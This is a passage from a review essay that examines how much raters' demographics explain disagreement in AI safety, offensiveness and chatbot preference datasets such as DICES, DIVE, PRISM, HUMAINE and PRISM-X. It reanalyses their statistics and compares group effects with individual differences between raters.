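Older raters tended to be more lenient, though Homan and colleagues contradict themselves on this. They write in their results that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts, but in a figure caption that "unsafe" verdicts decrease with age. The coefficients support the caption. "Unsafe" has the highest code, and the coefficient for age is negative. The coefficient for the severity of the conversation is positive, which confirms that positive means less safe. By the model's estimates, if a typical rater from Generation Z has a 30% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, a similar rater from Generation X or older has a chance of about 14%. The tendency does not hold for every conversation, and in the lynching-tree example older raters said "unsafe" more often.

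Homan and colleagues most emphasize their conclusion that there are strong intersectional effects, in which a combination of characteristics has an effect that the separate characteristics do not predict. In the clearest case, East Asian women were more lenient than their ethnicity and gender separately suggest. The estimate for South Asian women is in the opposite direction, but its interval includes zero. The estimated effect of low education among Indigenous raters is large, but its interval also includes zero, and there were only ten Indigenous raters.

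Homan and colleagues also compared combined characteristics with individual differences, using models of conversations whose severity experts had judged. They scored how well each model predicts a rating left out of the data, using the expected log predictive density, where higher is better. Adding all the combinations with ethnicity to the basic model raised the score by 6, while letting each rater have an individual sensitivity to severity raised it by 39. This test somewhat favours individual differences, because the model is fitted to the rater's other ratings. Still, people of the same background evidently differ in how they react to severity, and the recorded combinations capture little of that variation.

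### Agreement within groups and across them

Measures of agreement offer a way to study groups without a regression. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare how much members of a group agree with each other and with everyone else. Their main measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two raters give different verdicts on the same conversation. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if each rater gave the same verdicts but assigned them to conversations at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In DICES-350, safe verdicts outnumber unsafe ones by about two to one, so two people answering at random in those proportions would differ 44% of the time. An alpha of 0.17, typical for this dataset, means two raters differ about 37%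 of the time.

Prabhakaran and colleagues measure agreement with outsiders using a version of alpha in which one rater in each pair belongs to the group and the other does not. The Group Association Index is agreement within the group divided by agreement with outsiders. A value above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test significance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, as Biester and colleagues did with gender.

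No age or gender group in DICES-350 had a significant index on its own. These are the groups that did, with men and women for comparison:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
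| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |
| All men (not significant) | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.071 |
| All women (not significant) | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.916 |

Only the index for White men stays significant after correcting for the number of tests. White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". Two White men gave the same verdict roughly 71% of the time, compared with about 65% for a White man and a rater outside that group.

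The nine Asian women in DICES-350 agreed with each other less than with raters outside their group. This may be because the dataset's "Asian" category combines East Asian and South Asian raters. In Homan and colleagues' models, being a woman made East Asian raters more lenient and, less certainly, made South Asian raters stricter.

Even in the most cohesive group, alpha is only 0.24, so most of the disagreement would remain in a panel of people with the same ethnicity and gender. Some groups are less cohesive than average, which offsets the high scores. If we average the published figures over all five ethnic groups, weighting by the number of pairs, agreement is nearly the same between two people of the same ethnicity (0.172) and two people of different ethnicities (0.173). It is also close for combinations of ethnicity and gender, at 0.176 within groups and 0.173 between them. These averages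 are rough because each group has its own correction for chance.

These agreement figures are also evidence about the attribute-by-item interaction. When two groups differ by 34 percentage points on a conversation, as Black and White raters did on the lynching-tree example, raters from different groups disagree about it more often than raters from the same group. If gaps of that size, in either direction, were typical between ethnic groups, agreement would be about 0.26 higher within groups than across them. The actual difference is close to zero, so DICES-350 can't contain many conversations with large gaps, though it may contain some.

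The measure is also the main reason Prabhakaran and colleagues find no age effect while Homan and colleagues find a strong one. Suppose two raters each call 20% of conversations unsafe, at random. They will disagree 32% of the time. If one of them calls 40% unsafe instead, they will disagree 44% of the time. Expected disagreement rises by the same amount, so alpha stays at zero. The Group Association Index is therefore largely unaffected by a general difference in strictness, which is what the age coefficient measures. Older raters can be more lenient than younger ones without agreeing more among themselves about which conversations are unsafe.

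The data and the adjustments also differ. Homan and colleagues include the raters in India and hold ethnicity constant. In DICES-350, age and ethnicity overlap, since 18 of the 25 White raters belong to the oldest cohort by Prabhakaran and colleagues' count. The size of that cohort is uncertain because Prabhakaran and colleagues count 42 people in it, while Aroyo and colleagues count 27 among the same 104 raters.

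### Offensive comments in 21 countries

DICES has few raters in each group, and most come from a single country. *D3CODE* (2024), by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, released a dataset with 4,309 raters in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Prabhakaran and colleagues call this dataset D3. Each person rated about 40 English social media comments for offensiveness, and every comment has at least three ratings from each region. Half of the comments were ones on which earlier raters had tended to disagree, so agreement is probably lower than it would be for ordinary comments.

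Raters from the same region tend to agree more with each other than with raters from elsewhere here, unlike raters of the same ethnicity in DICES-350. Prabhakaran and colleagues report an index of 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, all significant after correction. But the differences behind these ratios are small. Averaged over the eight regions, alpha is 0.124 within a region and 0.105 between a region and the rest of the world.

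A ratio can also exaggerate differences when agreement is low everywhere. The highest index in D3, 2.23, is for raters over 50 in the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Their agreement with each other was 0.137, which is ordinary for D3. The index is high because their agreement with outsiders was only 0.061.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39.5% of the variance in the same ratings to individual differences, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. Country and region together make up about 8% of the stable differences between raters. Yet 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differ significantly in their average ratings, because the sample is large enough to detect very small gaps. Regional averages range from 0.80, in both the Sinosphere and Oceania, to 1.19, in the Arab countries, a gap of a little under 0.3 standard deviations.

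Region explains less than country partly because it combines countries whose raters differ. Raters in China gave an average rating below 0.6, much lower than raters elsewhere in the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues suggest that this may reflect norms of language use or peculiarities of the Chinese pool, where two-thirds of the raters were between 30 and 50.

Raters in D3 also answered a questionnaire about their moral values, and *D3CODE* sorts them into six clusters by their answers. One cluster is more cohesive than any region (its index is 1.46), but another has an index of only 0.75. On average, agreement within a moral cluster (0.115) is only slightly higher than agreement with outsiders (0.108), so these clusters separate the raters less well than regions do.

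### Generated images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, which extends the design of DICES to images. Its 637 raters are divided into 30 groups of roughly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age cohorts and five ethnicities. Each person rated the harmfulness of about 50 of the 1,000 images, together with the prompts that produced them, on a five-point scale, so each image has about 32 ratings. In choosing the images, Rastogi and colleagues favoured those on which safety-trained raters had been evenly split. Alpha across all raters is 0.24.

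They call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, but the average differences they report are small. For each pair of groups, they estimate the probability that a rater from one gives a higher score than a rater from the other, where 0.5 means no difference. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and the groups are of equal size, we can convert these probabilities into shares of variance:

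| Comparison, for harm to the rater | Probability of a higher score | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters over White raters | 0.57 | 1.5% |
| Women over men | 0.55 | 0.8% |
| Generation Z over Generation X | 0.503 | Almost zero |

The gaps were even smaller when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.502. Rastogi and colleagues report p < 0.01 for age, but with roughly 10,000 ratings per cohort, a probability of 0.503 would not normally differ significantly from one half, even if every rating came from a different person.

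In DIVE, as in DICES-350, some combinations of demographic groups are more cohesive than the broad groups. The index is 1.39 for Black raters in Generation Z and 1.30 for Black millennials, compared with 1.12 for Black raters overall, and all three are significant after correction. No combination of age and gender is significant. The results for young Black raters come from far larger groups than any combination in DICES-350, since each combination of age and ethnicity in DIVE has more than 40 raters.

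Rastogi and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. They then counted the images that, in at least half of the draws, the group's panel flagged as unsafe and the other panel did not. South Asian, Latine and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 such images among the 450 that concerned bias, or 5 to 6%. Women's panels flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men's panels did not flag.

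The simulation doesn't show how many of these differences would recur with new raters. An image with 32 ratings has only about six from each ethnic group, so each of the 100 draws of five contains nearly the same ratings. Goyal and colleagues' five-person pools had the same weakness. The gender comparison is more reliable because each image has about 16 ratings from women and 16 from men.

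## Ratings of chatbot responses by people with recorded backgrounds

In DICES and DIVE, many people judge the same item. Datasets of people's preferences between chatbot responses usually have only one rater per item, because each person writes their own prompts and nobody else sees the responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference dataset of this kind that also records the raters' backgrounds.

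The PRISM dataset covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They include samples of about 300 people each from the UK and the US that roughly match the census for age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone first completed a survey about their demographics, values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt, and the person scored every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, all from models available in 2023.

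Nearly every response has only one rater, so it is hard to separate the quality of a response from the reaction of the person who scored it. In three case studies, Kirk and colleagues compare topics, rankings and average outcomes rather than report shares of the variance in individual scores. The paper also gives an R² of 0.06 for a regression on the scores, but the predictors are features of the responses, such as length, formatting and refusals, so this R² does not measure how much demographics explain.

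### The choice of topic

Because people chose what to talk about, the scores a group gives depend on its questions as well as its tastes. To use Kirk and colleagues' example, suppose men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly. Men would then give GPT-4 lower scores even if they judged every response as women do.

In their first case study, Kirk and colleagues tested how much the topics people raise vary with their backgrounds. They sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics, excluding the 30% that fit none, and predicted each topic from the type of conversation and the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. With the type of conversation held constant, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men, and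 older people raised elections and travel more than younger people. Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

Associations like these can be clear and still explain very little. Climate change was the topic of 2.4% of the opening prompts. If one half of the raters brought it up twice as often as the other half, that difference would explain about 0.3% of the variance in who brought it up.

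People with different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts with nearly identical meanings, and 84% of these groups were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked "Does God exist?" The researchers could therefore compare people who had asked nearly the same thing. These people still preferred different responses, so the choice of topic cannot be the only source of disagreement.

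The matched prompts don't show that religion, or any other characteristic, explains the differences. With seven people in each group, a comparison would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 1.6 standard deviations, and a gap of 1.6 would mean that religion explained nearly 40% of the variance. The responses also varied, because people saw answers from different models.

### Model rankings by group

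In the second case study, Kirk and colleagues compared how different groups would rank the 21 models. To reduce the effect of topic, they used only the 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation, though this did not balance the subjects within each type. They ranked the models by how often each one scored higher than the others.

Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than overall, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people in Africa, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

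Much of a shift of seven places out of 21 could be chance rather than regional taste, because rankings from small samples move a good deal anyway. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, support was fairly even across the top ten models, so their order depended heavily on who was in the sample. PRISM has only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and the shifts that Kirk and colleagues highlight are the largest in each group. A fair test would compare the regional shifts with those in random groups of the same size.

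HUMAINE, a newer dataset, is large enough that chance is less of a problem. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models side by side, and picked the better one or declared a tie.

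Petrova and colleagues analysed the choices by giving each model a general skill score and adjusting it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. A rater's general leniency cancels out when they choose between two responses, so an age effect here means that age groups react differently to particular models.

Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If a group's ranking were unrelated to the overall one, the average difference would be about nine places. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

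Petrova and colleagues don't report how much of the variance in individual choices age explains, but rough arithmetic suggests it is small. Suppose the 28 models' win rates are evenly spread between 30% and 70%. Neighbouring models then differ by 1.5 percentage points, and a shift of 2.8 places corresponds to about 4 points. If age moves one model's chance of winning a close contest by 4 points, it explains 0.04² ÷ 0.25, or about 0.6%, of the variance in who picks that model. If it moves both models by that much in opposite directions, it explains about 2.6%. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so even smaller differences in taste could move them several places.

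Part of the age effect could also come from topics, because the rankings do not adjust for what people asked. HUMAINE also can't show what share of the stable differences between people age accounts for. Its 119,890 judgements include five for each comparison of two models, so there are only about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per person, which is too few to distinguish a lasting preference from a passing one.

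People aged 55 or over also declared ties more often than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% of the time versus 9.7%). Petrova and colleagues describe this as a 29% rise in indecisiveness. The difference explains less than 0.2% of the variance in whether someone declares a tie.

An appendix to their paper contains much larger percentages, which are easy to misread. Combinations of characteristics, such as politics with ethnicity, explain 7 to 50% of the variance in tie rates, but this is variance between the averages of demographic groups, which excludes differences between individuals within a group. In the US, the combinations typically moved a group's tie rate by a percentage point or less. The largest effect in the UK was 8.5 points, but some of the groups there were tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, had 26 observations, so their tie rate has a standard error of about six points.

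### One group choosing for everyone

A group difference that explains little of the variance in single scores can still matter when the group's average is used to make a decision. In PRISM's third case study, Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone, based on its members' highest average score, and then measured how well that model suited other people. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a census-matched sample. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

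Small panels were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. In the US, panels of men chose less well for the population than representative panels of the same size. The representative panels' choices had first-order stochastic dominance over the men's, meaning they were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. Panels of White people chose better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not White.

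Averaging makes this possible, as with the panels judging the lynching-tree conversation. If raters come from two groups of equal size, group membership might explain only 1% of the variance in individual scores for a model. It would then explain about half of the variance in the average scores of 100-person panels, if each panel were drawn entirely from one group. But only differences that favour one model over another affect which model a panel chooses.

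The simulation probably exaggerates the losses for people whom the panel leaves out, because the panels and the people they choose for come from the same sample of about 300. A representative panel includes some of the non-White people whose scores later measure the outcome, while an all-White panel includes none. The representative panel is therefore more likely to choose a model that those people happened to score highly by chance. Repeating the simulation with groups formed at random would show how large this advantage is.

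Kirk and colleagues also found that no model was a majority favourite. When US raters saw the most popular model alongside three others drawn at random, they gave it the highest score 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model will satisfy everyone's preferences. That may well be true, but the 45% is weak evidence for it, because a model answers some prompts better than others, so even people with identical tastes would not choose the same model every time.

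### Tuning a model to each person

If people want different things from a chatbot, a model adapted to one person's past preferences should please that person more than a model adapted to everyone's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with 530 of the original raters, who returned in September 2025. Each of them held four conversations and judged four versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, without knowing which was which:

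- The generic version was the model as Meta had released it.
- The pooled version had further training on the preferences of everyone in PRISM. The training made responses that people had preferred more likely and those they had rejected less likely.
- The personalised version had similar training, but it also learned a short numerical code for each person from that person's ratings and received the code along with every prompt.
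- The prompted version had no extra training. Its instructions contained a description of the person.

| Version | Share of first choices after one response | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Both kinds of training raised ratings, but training on pooled preferences produced three-quarters of the gain. The personalised version scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, a statistically significant but small difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. In the full rankings, the estimated chance that someone placed the personalised version above the pooled one was 51% (interval 49% to 53%).

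One explanation is that people largely want the same things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters in the first response multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. With length held constant, people gave higher ratings to answers that were more specific, more flattering and more relationship-seeking. Both trained versions had more of all these qualities than the untrained ones. A developer can learn such shared preferences from pooled data without knowing anything about individual raters.

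The small gain could equally mean that the method failed to learn how people differ. The personalised model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and had an average of about five conversations and 46 scored responses per person to learn from. Changing tastes are a less likely reason, since 92% of returning raters agreed that the wishes they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences. Even a perfect method would have limited accuracy, because people's ratings and rankings of the same conversations did not always agree on a favourite.

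Kirk and colleagues add that the pooled version may itself be somewhat personalised. Different people ask different questions, so a model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. If the returning raters brought up the same subjects as before, the pooled version could have produced responses suited to their tastes without any information about who they were.

Some of the 1.46-point advantage may not come from personal tastes, because the personalised and pooled versions differ in training method as well as in information about the rater. Nobody judged a version tuned to someone else. If people liked such a version as much as their own, the advantage would have to come from the training method.

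### Prompts built from demographics

The prompted version is closer to a test of demographics. For about half of the raters, the description in the instructions contained only demographics such as age, gender and employment. For the others, it also contained GPT-4o's summary of their conversations, ratings and stated wishes. The version with demographics alone scored 0.9 points lower, with an interval from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. People were about equally likely to choose either kind as their favourite.

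A footnote in the paper contradicts this result, giving average ratings of 52 for the demographic prompts and 59 for the summaries. These figures are close to the averages for the larger and smaller Llama models, respectively, in the prompted condition, so the footnote may be mislabeled.

Both kinds of prompt did worse than the generic model, so their similar results don't show that demographics are as informative as a person's past preferences. Two unhelpful prompts will do about equally well whatever information they contain. With these prompts, the models' first-turn responses averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic version, and this difference in length accounts for much of the poor result. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 6 points lower than the smaller one, which also suggests a problem with the prompts. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they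 didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models.

The experiment does give an indirect upper limit on how much demographics could explain. Each person chose a favourite in four conversations, so we can estimate how much people consistently differ in their preference for a version. Kirk and colleagues modelled who chose the prompted version, with an intercept for each person. After one response, these stable differences made up 6% of the variance that the model's other predictors left unexplained, and after the whole conversation, 17%. (Both figures assume a continuous scale underlying the yes-or-no outcome.) A person's demographics are the same in all four conversations, so their average effects could explain at most these shares, and probably explain much less.

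The rater intercepts made up 23% of the corresponding variance in the ratings, but much of that could come from some people giving higher ratings in general, which does not affect which version they choose. The limits of 6% and 17% apply to a single version of one chatbot and exclude any group differences that appear only on some topics. They are also imprecise because each person made only four choices.

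### Responses that are too similar to divide people

People can reveal a difference in values only if the responses they compare differ in those values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that this condition often fails. In their example, someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If all the responses are secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds, such as style, and the data will not show their disagreement. In the sum for paired choices, the interactions c(A) and c(B) are then nearly equal and cancel.

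Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens with 21 language models and everyday prompts, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. When a model produced four responses to the same prompt, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

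They also tried to train models to favour each of these values using PRISM's prompts and responses. Four standard methods worked poorly, even though PRISM's responses come from 21 models. The methods worked much better with deliberately diverse responses from a single model. This suggests that PRISM's responses vary too little, which is another reason why personalisation helped only slightly in PRISM-X, which learned people's tastes from the same responses. The lack of variety could also explain why group differences in PRISM are small.

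Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see what people choose when the responses do differ. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose between four responses to each. Three were hand-picked, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. In every country, a substantial proportion of people had average scores in each combination of the two dimensions, such as traditional with self-expression. The 21 models were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive when they answered in English, and their scores matched those of only 41% of people.

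The spread within countries suggests that nationality leaves much of the variation unexplained, but some spread would appear even if nobody had stable values, because each person's score on a dimension comes from roughly seven choices. If everyone picked at random between the traditional, balanced and secular responses, coded as 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. They would cluster around the balanced position, with people on both sides, as the real scores do. A better test for stable values would be to check whether people who chose traditional responses to half of the prompts also tended to choose them for the other half.

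Zhang and colleagues used deliberately varied responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For each of more than 2,500 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, and many raters took part in several conversations. Because different groups judged the same responses to these prompts, and the responses differ enough for values to matter, Community Alignment is better suited than PRISM or HUMAINE to estimating directly how much of people's choices demographics explain.

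## Predicting the ratings of people a model has not seen

Most of the shares reported so far measure how well demographics fit the ratings of people already in the data. A stricter test is to train a model on some people's ratings and have it predict those of held-out raters, whose ratings it has never seen. If demographics carry general information about how people judge, knowing a held-out rater's age, gender, race and education should make the predictions more accurate.

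Attributes unrelated to the ratings can fit known raters a little by chance, but their coefficients only add error when predicting for new people. Holding out raters also prevents what a model learned about individuals from being mistaken for what it learned about groups. A model that has seen a person's other ratings can estimate that person's strictness, the u(i) term in the sum from the first section. For a new person, u(i) is unknown, so only the two terms that contain demographics, b·x(i) and c(j)·x(i), can improve on a prediction made from the text alone.

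### Splitting the data by item or by rater

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison of the two kinds of test. It combines five datasets with US raters, including POPQUORN and DICES-350, for a published total of 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people. The preprint lists 147,297 ratings, mainly because it counts fewer safety ratings.

| Judgement | Items | Raters in training (rater split) | New raters in the test |
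|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 182 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 183 | 53 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 354 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 86 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,036 | 297 |

They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, to predict which answer a particular person gave to a particular text. It received one of four inputs:

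- the text alone
- the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text and a number identifying the rater
- the text, the demographics and the number

Orlikowski and colleagues trained each version 30 times from different random starting points. They scored the predictions with macro-averaged F1, which measures accuracy separately for each possible answer and averages the results, so rare answers count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

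The item split tested predictions on new texts, rated by people the model had already seen in training. Demographics improved the predictions somewhat for all five kinds of judgement, and identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifier made no substantial difference. Orlikowski and colleagues plot these scores without tabulating them, but even the best were around 0.5 or lower. A smaller experiment with another model, Mistral 7B, gave the same pattern for intimacy and offensiveness.

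Identifiers helped most with texts that divided the raters. Without rater information, the model's predictions were much further from the real spread of answers for these texts than for texts on which raters agreed. With identifiers, the distances were almost equal for both kinds of text, except in ratings of offensiveness.

In the rater split, the model had seen many of the test texts during training but none of the raters. Adding identifiers or demographics did not noticeably improve predictions over using the text alone. This is unsurprising for identifiers, since a new identifier carries no information about the rater. But demographic categories mean the same thing for new raters, so a model that had learned how age or race affects ratings should have been able to apply this to them.

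These splits contain 123 safety raters in total, but DICES-350 has 104 after unreliable raters are removed. The experiments therefore seem to have included 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. Including them could exaggerate the advantage of identifiers on this dataset, because someone who marks everything as safe is easy to predict from an identifier but not from age or education.

### Rare profiles as disguised identifiers

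Demographics helped with known raters but not with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that this was because the model was using combinations of characteristics to recognise individuals. Among the politeness raters, 24 were White women in their sixties with a college degree, but only one was a non-binary Asian college graduate aged 18 to 24, so that description identifies the person as well as an ID number would.

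To check this, they returned to the item split and compared people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test set to people with the most common combinations. Demographics improved predictions substantially for the unique profiles, but the gains for the common ones were neither consistent nor large.

This points to recognition because a model could predict strictness from demographic profiles even if demographics were unrelated to strictness. It would only have to memorise the average strictness of everyone with the same profile. For a person with a unique profile, that average is the person's own strictness. With four people to a profile, it would capture a quarter of the variance in strictness, and with 24, about 4%.

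One weakness of this comparison is that in four of the five datasets, all the common profiles used belonged to White raters. A model trained on text alone learns mostly from such raters, so its predictions already suit them, and adding demographics would improve those predictions less, even if the groups really differed.

Orlikowski and colleagues also suggest that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgement more strongly. They add that if demographics are informative mainly for rare profiles, the rater split could never show it, because a unique profile appears in either the training data or the test data but not both. They still think it more likely that the model recognizes individual raters, since explicit identifiers helped so much. This could be tested by shuffling the demographics so that each person keeps the same false profile throughout. If false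 profiles helped as much as real ones, recognition would be the whole explanation.

### How much the failure rules out

Most of these datasets have too few people for a model to learn from, so the failure with new raters doesn't show that demographics carry no information. In POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, demographics explain about 9% of the stable differences between raters, according to the earlier estimate. The rater split leaves 183 raters for training. If a regression estimated 16 demographic coefficients from them, errors in the coefficients would add roughly as much variance to its predictions for new raters as the demographics removed. Shrinking uncertain coefficients towards zero would help a little, but the expected gain would still be close to zero even if the 9% is correct.

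The sentiment data give a better test because, with 1,036 people in training, such errors would reduce the share of variance explained by less than 2 percentage points. Demographics still made almost no difference to predictions for the 297 new raters.

The F1 score could also miss a small benefit, since it depends only on whether the model's single best guess is right. Suppose 60% of older people and 55% of younger people call a tweet "somewhat negative". The best guess is the same for both groups, so knowing a rater's age would not change the score, even though it would improve the predicted probabilities.

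Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that their results may be due more to the small effect of demographics on these ratings than to language models failing to learn it. They cite Hu and Collier, who found that demographics explained little of the variance. On this reading, the two kinds of evidence agree, since demographics explain a few per cent of the variance in a fitted regression, which is too little to improve a best guess about someone the model has not seen.

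### The ecological fallacy

In an earlier experiment, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics improve a model's predictions when it is already trained on each person's own ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, taken from the data Kumar and colleagues had collected. Their baseline was a language model with a separate final layer for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. They then added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as all women or all people aged 25 to 34. For comparison, they assigned people at random to groups of the same sizes, which gives the model the same extra capacity without any demographic information.

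These are the F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for some of the groups:

| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| Aged 65 or older | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Master's degree | 69.7 | 69.6 | 69.5 |

Models with layers for real demographic groups sometimes did slightly better than models without group layers, but models with layers for random groups usually did just as well, so the small gains came mostly from the extra layers. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that none of the differences is statistically significant, although their appendix reports significant differences on a few individual test sets, at most two of twelve for any group after correction.

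They explain the result with the ecological fallacy. White raters may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but that doesn't make it true of every White rater. Once a model has examples of someone's judgements, the average for that person's group adds little.

If nothing else is known about a person, their group's average is still a reasonable starting point for predicting their ratings, as Orlikowski and colleagues also say. The fallacy is to treat that average as a description of the individual. Race was informative in this way for the lynching-tree conversation, even though guesses based on it were often wrong.

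The experiment could not measure that kind of benefit, because everyone in the test was also in the training data, with about 17 ratings each. If these people were as consistent as POPQUORN's raters, the average of 17 ratings would already reflect about 84% of the variance in their strictness (17 × 0.24 ÷ (1 + 16 × 0.24)), and demographics could help explain only the rest. The result shows that demographics are redundant once a developer has a modest number of a person's ratings, not that they are uninformative. The toxicity ratings also covered comments of every kind, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group layers to help more when the texts are about the groups themselves.

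### Earlier results in favour of demographics

Several studies from the same period reported that demographics improve predictions. To provide evidence about groups in general, such a study needs to test the model on new raters, or at least compare demographics with rater identifiers. Otherwise, the demographics may only be helping the model recognise individual people.

*When the Majority Is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) compared demographics with rater identifiers. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, adding demographics to the text improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding identifiers made them worse. This contradicts *Beyond Demographics*, where identifiers were far more useful than demographics.

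One possible reason is that there was too little data for each person. An identifier is useless for predicting the ratings of someone who is not in the training data, and nearly useless for someone with only a few ratings there. If identifiers did worse than text alone, the model probably could not learn much about individuals, so identifiers were easy to beat. The gain over text alone matters more, but it would be evidence of information that generalizes across people only if the test raters were not in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues' description of the study does not make clear whether they were.

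*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts how individual people would rate a comment, so that a developer can assemble a "jury" with a chosen composition. The model combines the text with a learned numerical code (an embedding) for each person and each demographic group. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Gordon and colleagues compared the full model with a version that had only group information, and compared that version with a baseline that predicted a single combined label for everyone. Neither comparison shows whether adding group codes to individual codes improves the predictions.

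*Venire* (2024), a paper on content moderation, instead reports that the same study found demographic features added little. Either way, the study is weak evidence for demographics. The individual codes improved predictions substantially, which is possible only if many of the test raters were also in the training data.

Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, predicted how much the raters of a text would disagree, rather than their individual ratings. Adding the raters' demographics to the text, either for the whole group or for one person at a time, improved the predictions. This may help decide which texts need more raters, but a model can predict that a text will be divisive without knowing who will be on which side. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising recurring raters, since the study does not compare demographics with rater identifiers.

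### Newer models built around demographics

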